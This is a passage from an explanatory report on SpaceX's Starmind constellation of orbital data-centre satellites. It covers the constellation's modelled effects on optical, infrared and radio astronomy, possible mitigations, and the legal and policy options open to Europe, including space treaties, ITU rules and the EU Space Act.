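He tested two kinds of camera. FORS2, on ESO's Very Large Telescope at Paranal, represents traditional cameras. It photographs a patch of sky a tenth of a degree wide, typically for five minutes. The Rubin Observatory's camera covers 3.5 degrees, seven times the width of the full Moon, in 15 or 30 seconds. The simulation used 15-second exposures, and 30-second exposures would have twice as many satellite trails.

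For each camera, Hainaut estimated the share of the image that trails would cover. He assumed that every trail crosses the whole field of view and is 5 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). On FORS2, one trail covers about 1.4% of the image. He didn't subtract overlaps, so the total can exceed 100%, meaning that trails cover the average pixel more than once.

With the Sun 21 degrees below the horizon, about an hour and 40 minutes after sunset at Paranal, FORS2 would record an average of 4.3 trails per exposure when pointed straight up, covering 6% of the image. Pointed 30 degrees above the horizon toward the Sun, it would record 11.5 trails, covering 16%. Losses would peak at 28% where the satellites bunch together. Paranal loses about 10% of its observing time to weather and up to 3% to equipment failure, so satellites could become its largest source of lost data.

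FORS2's losses would stay above 1% all night, except for about two hours in the middle of the night in spring and autumn and four in winter.

The Rubin camera would cope better with faint satellites, because each trail covers a smaller share of its wide image. But it has 189 light-sensing chips packed closely together, and a trail bright enough to saturate one of them also creates a series of false trails on that chip and its neighbors. Brightness therefore matters enormously:

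| Satellite magnitude at 550 km | Rubin image lost | Sky background added, unresolved satellites | Sky background added, scattered light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1–3% | 0.6–1.5% | 0.1–0.15% |
| 6 | 39% to more than 100% | 1.5–3.8% | 0.3–0.4% |
| 5 | more than 100% | 3.7–9.5% | 0.7–0.9% |

The last two columns cover the faint glow that satellites would add to the sky. It would come from satellites too faint for an instrument to record separately and from light from all the satellites that scatters in the air. Large telescopes would record nearly every satellite as a trail, so the glow would mostly affect all-sky cameras and spectrographs, which spread light into its colors. The best observatories try to keep artificial light below 1% of the natural background, and even magnitude-7 satellites could exceed that limit for those instruments.

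### What people would see

If every satellite met the magnitude-7 target, almost none would be visible without binoculars or a telescope. If they were magnitude 5 instead, close to 2,000 would be bright enough to see one hour after sunset, compared with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 stars. A caption in the study gives magnitude 6 for a similar count, but that appears to be a mistake because the caption also lists 247 satellites brighter than magnitude 5. A magnitude-6 satellite would look that bright only within about 350 km, which is closer than any satellite in the simulation.

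SpaceX's current layout starts at 550 km, so it has none of the lowest and brightest satellites in Hainaut's model. In its July summary of the study, *Beyond the limit* (2026), ESO estimated that hundreds of satellites would be visible for much of the night, and up to several thousand at certain times. That forecast assumes the satellites miss their brightness target.

### How far to trust the numbers

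Hainaut acknowledged that SpaceX's dawn-dusk satellites would be above the horizon only in twilight, but he spread those 500,000 satellites over ordinary orbits to evaluate the effect of a full million. His results therefore probably overstate the damage in the dark hours. Halving the number of satellites would reduce FORS2's losses from 6–16% to roughly 3–8%, still more than it loses to equipment failures. This correction is rough because the losses also depend on where the satellites bunch together. Spreading the dawn-dusk satellites over ordinary orbits also understates the damage in twilight.

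Brightness is a bigger uncertainty. The method predicts the brightness of Starlink satellites to within about one magnitude, good enough for FORS2. For Rubin, an error of one magnitude could be the difference between losing 1% of an image and 39%.

SpaceX hasn't published a measured or predicted magnitude for AI1. AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird satellites, which connect ordinary phones, have 223-square-meter antennas and a magnitude of about 3.1 at 550 km, 36 times brighter than the IAU limit. AI1's solar arrays would be about four times as large, so to meet the limit, each square meter of them would have to send about 150 times less light to the ground than a square meter of BlueBird antenna does. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SpaceX, because a BlueBird's antenna faces the Earth, whereas AI1's panels would face the Sun and observers would often see their unlit backs.

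Measurements of existing objects support Hainaut's main conclusion. *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (2026) analyzed 32 million observations of satellites, rockets and debris that the MMT9 observatory recorded in 2025. It concludes that, with a million more satellites, nearly all exposures lasting a few seconds and covering a few degrees of sky may be compromised for several hours each night. Rubin's exposures match that duration and sky coverage fairly well.

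Collisions could brighten the sky further. Hainaut cites a 2021 estimate by Kocifaj and colleagues that debris associated with a large satellite population could add about 10% to the sky's natural background brightness. He says the estimate needs refining, but 10% is far more than the glow he calculated for a million magnitude-7 satellites.

### Starmind and the mirror satellites

News reports often describe the study as a warning about 1.7 million satellites, the total for 33 planned constellations on a list kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell. Starmind accounts for one million of the satellites, E-Space's Cinnamon for more than 300,000, and two Chinese constellations for nearly 100,000 each.

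Reflect Orbital's mirror satellites, which would shine sunlight onto the ground at night, make up less than 3% of the total. The FCC has approved only one test satellite, but Hainaut also simulated the 5,000 the company wants by 2030 and the 50,000 it wants by 2035. They would do a different kind of damage:

| Constellation | Satellites | FORS2 image lost | Rubin image lost | Sky background added by scattered light |
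|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, Amazon Leo, OneWeb and GuoWang | 64,526 | 0.1–0.6% | not listed | 0.01–0.02% |
| Starmind at magnitude 7 | 1,000,000 | 6–16% | 1–3% | 0.1–0.15% |
| Mirrors, 2030 plan | 5,000 | 0.02–0.07% | 3–12% | 27–37% |
| Mirrors, 2035 plan | 50,000 | 0.2–0.7% | 31% to more than 100% | 270–370% |

Starmind's main problem is the number of satellite trails, while the mirrors would light up the whole sky. Even from outside its beam, each mirror would look about as bright as Venus, and with a fleet of 50,000, roughly 1,300 could be in view at once. Headlines about a night sky three or four times brighter refer to that fleet, not to the satellites the FCC approved for SpaceX.

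### What astronomers would lose

ESO warns that the planned constellations would make it harder to observe distant galaxies, some Earth-like planets and asteroids that could hit Earth.

When astronomers photograph galaxies, they can often combine many exposures and discard the pixels that satellites crossed, but this would take more telescope time. Surveys that count faint galaxies would lose usable area, and a dim trail that the software missed could distort the measurements. If the satellites brightened the sky itself, exposure times for the faintest objects would have to rise in proportion. That increase would be small if Starmind's satellites were magnitude 7, but at magnitude 5 some instruments would need almost 10% more time.

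Many searches for planets use spectrographs to measure slight changes in the colors of a star's light. A spectrograph often can't record a passing satellite as a separate trail, so sunlight reflected by the satellite mixes with the starlight. The reflected light carries the Sun's pattern of colors, and astronomers may not notice the contamination. This would be especially troublesome in searches for small, Earth-like planets, whose signals are extremely weak.

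Asteroid searches can tolerate fewer spoiled images because the target moves. Software finds an asteroid by comparing several images taken at different times, and if a satellite trail covers the asteroid in one of them, astronomers can't retake that image with the asteroid in the same place. Asteroids approaching from the Sun's direction are especially hard to find because telescopes have to look for them low in the sky during twilight. Starmind's dawn-dusk satellites would be most numerous at that time, the period that Hainaut's simulation understates.

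Rubin is especially vulnerable because it was built to photograph the whole southern sky repeatedly and find things that move or change. Its main jobs include searching for near-Earth objects and rare, short-lived events, and making deep, wide surveys of galaxies, all of which *Impact of Satellite Constellations on Observations with the 80-cm Telescope* (2026) lists among the most vulnerable kinds of astronomy.

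### Infrared light

Hainaut's simulation covered visible light, but Starmind would also be bright in infrared. AI1's radiators would shed its average heat at about 62 °C, and at that temperature their glow would peak at a wavelength of about 8.7 micrometers. The atmosphere is fairly transparent around that wavelength, and infrared telescopes on the ground observe in that range. The radiators would glow even in the Earth's shadow, as long as batteries kept the chips running.

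SpaceX has said it is discussing the satellites' infrared light with the National Science Foundation (NSF), but it can't reduce the total amount they emit unless they use less power. It could only choose which way the radiators face, within the limits that cooling allows.

### Radio astronomy

Radio telescopes can work day and night, and satellites would still interfere with them from within the Earth's shadow. Hainaut describes three sources of interference: a satellite can beam a signal straight at a telescope, weaker signals can leak from the sides of the satellite's antenna, and its electronics can emit unintended radio waves.

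Starmind should cause less of the first two problems than a constellation of the same size that sent internet traffic by radio. Its radios would normally be off, though heavy use of Starmind could increase Starlink's radio traffic to the ground.

Unintended radio noise is harder to predict. Power converters and computer circuits emit radio waves as they rapidly switch currents on and off, unless engineers shield them well. In 2023, astronomers using LOFAR, a European radio telescope, reported such noise from Starlink satellites at frequencies between 110 and 188 megahertz. A 2024 follow-up found that newer Starlinks were up to 32 times as bright as earlier ones at such frequencies.

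AI1 would handle several times as much power as today's Starlinks, but it wouldn't necessarily leak more radio noise, because a metal enclosure can block most of it. SpaceX has published no measurements, though, and switching off a satellite's transmitter wouldn't stop the noise from its computers. The noise from many satellites would also add up, even if each one were faint.

### What could reduce the damage

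SpaceX has covered the undersides of some Starlink satellites with a mirror-like film that reflects sunlight away from the Earth. According to SpaceX figures cited by Hainaut, the film's main reflected beam is ten million times as bright as the light it scatters in other directions, a ratio 100 times higher than an earlier version's. Dark paint can help too, but it absorbs more sunlight and gets hotter, which makes it a poor choice for radiators and increases the satellite's infrared glow.

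**Orientation.** Operators can turn a satellite or its solar panels so that less light reaches the ground. A data center satellite has less freedom to do this than a communications satellite because it needs so much power. Turning AI1's panels 30 degrees away from the Sun would cut their output by 13%.

Both methods would help Rubin greatly if they made satellites fainter than magnitude 7. They would help FORS2 much less, because it would still detect the trails. Satellites would have to dim to about magnitude 11, some 40 times fainter than the magnitude 7 target, to disappear from a five-minute exposure.

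If operators publish accurate orbits, astronomers can schedule observations around satellites by pointing telescopes elsewhere or waiting until a satellite has passed. This works when satellites are sparse. With the 64,526 satellites in Hainaut's smaller scenario, about 86% of FORS2 exposures pointing straight up would have no trail, assuming satellites arrive at random. With a million, the figure would be about 1%. Astronomers could observe the parts of the sky already in the Earth's shadow or save their most sensitive work for the middle of the night, but those hours are already in demand. They could also take shorter exposures, though reading out each image takes time and adds noise.

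**Image processing.** Software can find satellite trails and mark the affected pixels so that astronomers don't use them, but it can't recover what was behind the trails. It also has trouble with the false trails in Rubin's images, which can spread far beyond the satellite's path.

Hainaut concluded that all operators together should keep fewer than about 100,000 satellites in orbit, all of them fainter than magnitude 7. That limit would keep losses from satellites to about the level caused by equipment failures. He told ESO that 100,000 was "not a hard number" and that he would prefer 50,000.

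SpaceX's license requires 100,000 Starmind satellites by November 2035, which would use up the entire allowance even without the more than 17,000 active satellites already in orbit. A fleet of 10,000 would fit within it, but only if the satellites were faint enough. Hainaut found that Rubin would lose 3% of its images' area to 2,000 satellites of magnitude 6 and 30% to 20,000, which implies a loss of about 15% for 10,000.

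### SpaceX's promises

In its March reply to critics, SpaceX told the FCC that reducing brightness was a "core design criterion" for Starmind. It promised to apply the approach it uses for Starlink, with the same magnitude-7 target, and to keep working with the NSF. SpaceX has tested several coatings to dim its satellites and published its methods for other operators to use.

The American Astronomical Society pointed out in the licensing dispute that most Starlinks still miss the brightness target. The title of *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits* (2026) indicates that other operators' satellites do too. SpaceX hasn't said whether it would delay or redesign Starmind if the first satellites were too bright. A small initial batch would let astronomers measure their brightness before the company built thousands more.

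The reported conditions of the Starmind order include no brightness limit because the FCC's Space Bureau considers astronomy outside its jurisdiction. But the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Reflect Orbital's July license did include the company's commitment to coordinate with NASA and the NSF to protect optical astronomy. A similar commitment from SpaceX would be useful, but coordination alone wouldn't set a maximum brightness or reduce the number of satellites.

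### Reactions to the approval

ESO's director general, Andreas Kaufer, said in a December 2 statement that the project would "fundamentally alter the night sky for everyone on the planet". ESO acknowledged that SpaceX and other companies were making individual satellites fainter, but argued that a million of them would produce more streaks than astronomers could handle. It also warned about radio noise, air pollution and collisions, and called for international assessment of such projects.

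Kaufer's warning about the night sky describes the risk fairly. Whether people would notice the change depends mostly on whether SpaceX meets its brightness target. People in northern Europe would see fewer satellites than people in Chile or North Africa. ESO's case about professional astronomy is stronger, because the number of trails would be a problem even if SpaceX met the target.

Britain's Royal Astronomical Society and the IAU worked with ESO on its earlier submission to the FCC, and the submission relied on Hainaut's study. The FCC received nearly 1,500 comments on SpaceX's application. In July, ESO's Betty Kioko, who coordinated the submission, called the SpaceX and Reflect Orbital proposals "an existential threat" to optical astronomy. That description is too strong for Starmind alone if its satellites stay fainter than magnitude 7, because most of each image would still be usable,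 according to Hainaut's figures.

The American Astronomical Society, whose petition the Bureau rejected, warned again after the approval that the constellation could disrupt research (Keith, 2026, *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky*). BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Impact astronomy, pollute the atmosphere, risk major collisions* (2026) reported ESO's statement to amateur stargazers two days later and noted that supporters see Starmind as an alternative to building data centers on the ground.

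## What can Europe and other countries do about it?

Foreign governments can decide whether SpaceX may sell Starmind's service to their residents and on what terms, but they can't cancel SpaceX's license or keep the satellites from passing overhead. The European Union could make that decision for its 27 member countries. It is negotiating a law that might cover Starmind, but the law probably won't apply until around the end of the decade.

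### Who answers for a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the foundation of space law. More than 110 countries have joined it, including the United States, China and the large European countries. Under the treaty, any country may use space without asking the others, and none may claim territory there. A government controls the airspace over its land, but that control does not extend to satellites 550 km up.

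Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to provide "authorization and continuing supervision". A country with a complaint about Starmind would therefore take it to the US government. Article VIII gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the country that registers it. If Starmind's satellites are on the American register, as Starlink's are, no other country may move them or switch them off. That applies to dead satellites too, so Europe couldn't remove one from a busy orbit without American consent.

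The treaty and the Liability Convention of 1972 also make governments pay for damage. If part of a satellite hits something on the ground, the country that launched it is liable even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. For a collision in orbit, the victim has to prove fault. If a Starmind fragment hit one of Canada's RADARSAT satellites, Canada would have to show where the fragment came from and that SpaceX or the US government was at fault. The convention covers injuries and damaged property, so astronomers probably could not claim for spoiled images.

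Article IX is the most useful part for Starmind's critics. It requires countries to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. A country that has reason to expect its activities to cause "potentially harmful interference" with others' peaceful use of space must consult them first, and they can also request a consultation. European governments could request one about collisions, and perhaps about telescopes, though it is debatable whether observing space from the ground counts as using it. But the duty is only to consult, so the United States could do that and leave the plan unchanged.

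China tried something similar in December 2021. It told the United Nations that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites, and reminded the United States of its responsibility under the treaty. The United States replied that the encounters hadn't met its threshold for an emergency warning. Starlink has grown several times larger since then.

### Radio rules stop short of the main problems

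Governments file descriptions of their companies' satellites, radio frequencies and orbits with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and other governments can object if they expect interference. Later systems generally have to avoid interfering with earlier ones. For Starmind, these rules mostly concern the backup radios. A government whose satellites suffer interference can complain through the ITU, but it can't fine anyone or shut down a transmitter.

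The radio rules of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) end at 3,000 GHz. Satellite lasers typically work at around 193,000 GHz, so the rules wouldn't cover Starmind's main links, which would use lasers. The ITU also sets no limit on how many satellites a country may launch, how bright they may be or how much metal they may leave in the atmosphere. Its next treaty conference, planned for Shanghai in late 2027, will consider better protection for radio telescopes against the combined signals of large constellations. That could help radio astronomers, but it wouldn't reduce the satellites' brightness.

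| Action | Can a foreign government do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Cancel the license | No |
| Keep the satellites from passing overhead | No |
| Limit their number, brightness or re-entries | No |
| Refuse to license ground stations and Starlink dishes on its territory | Yes |
| Set conditions for selling Starmind's services to its residents | Yes |
| Refuse to buy those services for public bodies | Yes |
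| Claim compensation for debris damage | Yes, but it must prove fault if the damage is in orbit |

Refusing to allow ground stations wouldn't achieve much, because the satellites could send their answers down to another country, and those answers could then reach Europe over the ordinary internet. Conditions on sales are more powerful, but SpaceX could avoid them by serving Europeans from its data centers on the ground and selling Starmind's computing elsewhere. The satellites would still cross Europe's sky. To influence the whole constellation, the EU would have to make good conduct in orbit a condition for selling any satellite service in Europe, including Starlink.

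### The EU Space Act

The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act on June 25, 2025, to replace a patchwork of national laws with one set of rules. According to *Regulating space*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, the act would set minimum standards for choosing orbits, tracking objects, avoiding collisions and debris, disposing of old satellites and sharing position data. Constellations would have extra duties. In the Commission's original text, these were strictest for "giga-constellations" of 1,000 or more satellites, a category that would include Starmind at its authorized maximum of one million.

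The European Parliament's industry committee adopted its position on the EU Space Act by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions (*MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, The Brussels Times, November 19, 2026). The law aims, among other things, to reduce light pollution. The committee wants a common method for calculating a mission's environmental footprint, on Earth and in space, from manufacture to disposal, but would exempt small and medium-sized companies. It also asked the Commission to study the space industry's effects on the climate.

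None of the reported provisions would cap the number of satellites. The footprint method could still be useful if it made SpaceX disclose its satellites' mass and materials, information scientists need to study pollution from re-entries. But a method that counted only carbon dioxide would miss soot and alumina.

Parliament's committee is ready to negotiate, but the member states have been slower. In a May 8 progress report, they agreed the text was improving but listed several unsettled issues, including how to treat companies from outside the EU, according to the US Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). Every member state had reserved its position. When ministers met on May 29, they found the act wasn't ready and passed it to the Irish presidency, according to de Selding's *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back*.

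Ministers want different things from the space act. In Agence Europe's *member states note progress on space act*, Denmark's Christina Egelund asked for requirements based on established standards and focused on safety and debris, and for lighter, more flexible governance. Poland's Michał Baranowski wanted effective European governance and safeguards for member states.

In late 2025, Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, expected final adoption of the EU Space Act in 2027. A Commission official expected its rules to apply by the end of the decade, according to ISS Tracker's *European Parliament member sees support for EU Space Act there*. SpaceX hopes to have its first Starmind satellites in orbit before then.

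### Would it bind SpaceX?

The EU Space Act would apply to SpaceX if it sold services from space in the EU, but the details could leave the law with almost no effect. A foreign company could gain access to the EU market in two ways. It could register with the EU and obtain a certificate, which could take up to 12 months, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback*. Or the Commission could declare the rules of the company's home country equivalent to the EU's.

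That second route matters most for Starmind because, if the Commission accepted American rules as equivalent, SpaceX could sell in Europe under an FCC license that has no reported brightness limit and required no environmental review. Parliament's committee wants equivalence decisions to expire after four years, with a possible one-year renewal, and to depend on European companies getting similar access abroad. The expiry would let the EU reconsider regularly, but a reciprocal trade deal could meet the access condition without making any satellite dimmer.

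It is also unclear whether an AI answer computed in orbit would count as a service the act covers. *Space-Based Data Providers in the EU and U.S* (Oh Lam, 2026) found that the March 2026 draft defined "space-based data provider" circularly and that the term matched no established category in EU law. Starlink's internet service is a much clearer case. Under the Commission's proposal, fines could reach 2% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $370 million based on SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

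In November 2025, the US government complained to the Commission that the act would burden US companies. The extra duties for the largest constellations would fall mostly on those companies. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that Washington also objected to rules meant to stop "gatekeeper" companies from passing on data from satellites that don't comply. The EU Council's own lawyers questioned whether those rules were proportionate.

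The United States can retaliate. In late November, the FCC was preparing a December vote on mirroring foreign countries' satellite rules, according to SatNews' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX Starmind Constellation of Up to One Million Orbital Data* (2026). If that means treating foreign operators as their governments treat American ones, a strict Space Act could cost European satellite companies business in the United States.

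### Europe's reaction to the approval

Scientists reacted first. *Starmind autorisé à un million de satellites* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the European Southern Observatory criticized the approval within a day. In Germany, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Rechenzentren im All* (2026) reported on November 26 that scientists considered the plan a dangerous fantasy.

Among politicians, the argument has been mostly about money. On December 4, Andrius Kubilius, the EU's commissioner for defense and space, warned of 30% cuts to space funding in the EU's next long-term budget (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Συμβούλιο Ανταγωνιστικότητας*, Cyprus News Agency). Ministers meeting that day agreed on a position about the agency that runs the EU's space program. The next day, Euronews' *SpaceX, gardien de l’espace* (2026) reported an industry executive's warning that SpaceX had become a gatekeeper and that European satellites could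 be stuck on the ground.

The European Space Agency (ESA), which is separate from the EU and doesn't license satellites, said in October that it was following the Space Act negotiations closely. Ministers from its member states will meet in Rome on December 15, but the preparations described in ESA (2026) concerned space exploration.

### Restrict, build or stay on the ground

One country's regulator has authorized a system that would affect everyone's sky and atmosphere, while saying that it has no power over brightness and needs no environmental review. Europeans who want to restrict such constellations can therefore argue that if other countries don't set limits, perhaps nobody will.

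One objection to European limits is that they might restrict only European companies. If American and Chinese companies kept launching, Europe would lose an industry and still have the satellites overhead. Elena Donazzan, who leads Parliament's work on the Space Act, argued in May that Europe must attract investment as well as set standards (*Europe must compete in the new space race, not just regulate*, 2026). Olivier Lemaitre, speaking for European industry in *The EU Space Act*, wanted companies to be partners in the law as well as subject to it. This is a good objection to a cap on European satellites, but a weaker one to conditions that apply equally to everyone selling in Europe.

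Others want Europe to build its own constellations. If computing in orbit becomes cheap, Europe could depend on a single American company for the rockets, the network and the computers. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for large-scale investment in space, and France, Germany and Italy asked for at least €60 billion, according to El Español's *Europa acelera su apuesta espacial para acortar la brecha con Starlink* (2026). The EU's main project, IRIS², is a secure communications network of about 290 satellites and isn't designed to run AI.

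Rockets are the main obstacle to a European Starmind. Europe's Ariane 6 can carry about 21.6 tons to low orbit, enough for seven satellites of three tons each, and it isn't reusable. A gigawatt of computing would require about 8,300 satellites like SpaceX's AI1, or nearly 1,200 Ariane 6 launches. At ten launches a year, that would take 119 years. Europe could buy launches from SpaceX, but it would then depend on the company it was trying to replace. Spending more on reusable rockets makes sense whatever happens to orbital data centers, but it doesn't yet make sense for Europe to build its own Starmind.

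Building data centers on the ground is the cheapest of the three choices today. In 2025, the Commission announced plans to mobilize €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Each would have about as many chips as 1,400 AI1 satellites, and technicians could repair and upgrade it.

Europe has grid bottlenecks too. Around Dublin, the operator in effect stopped accepting new data centers for several years. Data centers on the ground don't guarantee independence either, because American companies supply most of Europe's cloud computing and the chips come from abroad. But money spent on power lines and generation would be useful even if demand for AI fell short, so building on the ground is the better choice until someone has shown that a large data center works in orbit at a competitive price.

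### What the ASCEND study found

Europe had studied data centers in space before SpaceX applied. The EU funded a study called ASCEND (Advanced Space Cloud for European Net zero emission and Data sovereignty), led by the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space. The other members included Airbus, the rocket maker ArianeGroup, Orange, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the German space agency DLR and the climate consultancy Carbone 4. The group published the results in June 2024.

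The design used far fewer and larger units than Starmind. Each block would have a surface area of 6,300 square meters and supply roughly 770 kilowatts, more than six times AI1's average. A rocket would launch one block at a time, and robots would assemble the blocks at an altitude of about 1,400 km.

| Stage | Blocks | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2036, start of commercial service | 13 | 10 megawatts |
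| 2050 | 1,300 | 1 gigawatt |
| Full Starmind, for comparison | 1,000,000 satellites | 120 gigawatts |

The team concluded that the system was technically feasible and could earn back several billion euros by 2050. For it to benefit the climate, Europe would need a new rocket with a tenth of the life-cycle emissions of existing rockets. Otherwise, emissions from building and launching the data centers would cancel too much of the savings from using sunlight.

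No European rocket meets that condition. The benefit would also depend on which electricity the orbital data center replaced. French power is mostly nuclear and emits only a few hundredths of a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so moving a data center from France to orbit would save very little. Moving one off a coal-heavy grid would save far more, whether it went to orbit or to France.

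ASCEND's altitude is also a drawback, because a failed block at 1,400 km would stay in orbit for many centuries unless a robot removed it. Thales Alenia Space is developing satellite-servicing robots in another EU-funded project, EROSS. It has also worked with Microsoft on a small computer that went to the International Space Station in 2024 to process images of the Earth, a much smaller job than running a cloud service.

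### European data in American satellites

European law would still apply to Europeans' data in orbit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever their computers are. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output that people use there. SpaceX would have the same duties for its chatbot Grok whether the chips were in Memphis or 700 km up. If it only rented computing power to another AI developer, most of the AI Act's duties would fall on that developer.

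Exporting the data is more complicated because the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to "third countries", and orbit isn't a country. But European regulators focus on where the company receiving the data is, so they would probably treat sending data to a Starmind satellite as a transfer to the United States. Since 2023, an EU–US agreement has allowed such transfers to companies that join it. The EU's highest court struck down its two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, over American surveillance.

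Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can also demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Data on a Starmind satellite would be no more exposed to these demands than data in an American-owned data center in Frankfurt, but German officials can inspect the data center, and nobody can visit a satellite. European regulators would have to rely on SpaceX's records and on encryption, which is harder to use when the chips have to read the data to compute with it. The best legal argument for building European satellites is that France or Germany would have jurisdiction over any satellite it registered.

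### China and an international assessment

China is planning its own large constellations and orbital data centers. It might join European complaints about American satellites, but it has little reason to support a limit that would also apply to its own.

A new treaty is unlikely because the UN's committee on outer space decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any binding rule. The committee's scientific agenda includes the effects of large satellite constellations on astronomy until 2029, and those discussions could at least produce an agreed account of the damage.

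ESO has called for international assessment of projects like Starmind, and governments could start one without a new treaty. The United States is a party to the Montreal Protocol, whose scientific advisers already review threats to the ozone layer every few years and have considered rocket launches. They could examine Starmind's soot and alumina. A majority of the UN General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice whether a country must assess its constellations' environmental effects on other countries. In its 2025 climate opinion, the court said that countries have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court's advisory opinions aren't binding, but they can shape later negotiations and court cases.

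Foreign governments can also try to influence the FCC. SpaceX has to apply again before it can deploy satellites above 600 km, and the FCC accepts comments from abroad, as it did from ESO. European governments could ask the FCC to require brightness measurements, a full list of the satellites' materials and a study of combined collision risk before it allows the higher orbits. The FCC could ignore them, but SpaceX would still have a reason to provide some of this information if the Space Act made it a condition for selling in Europe.
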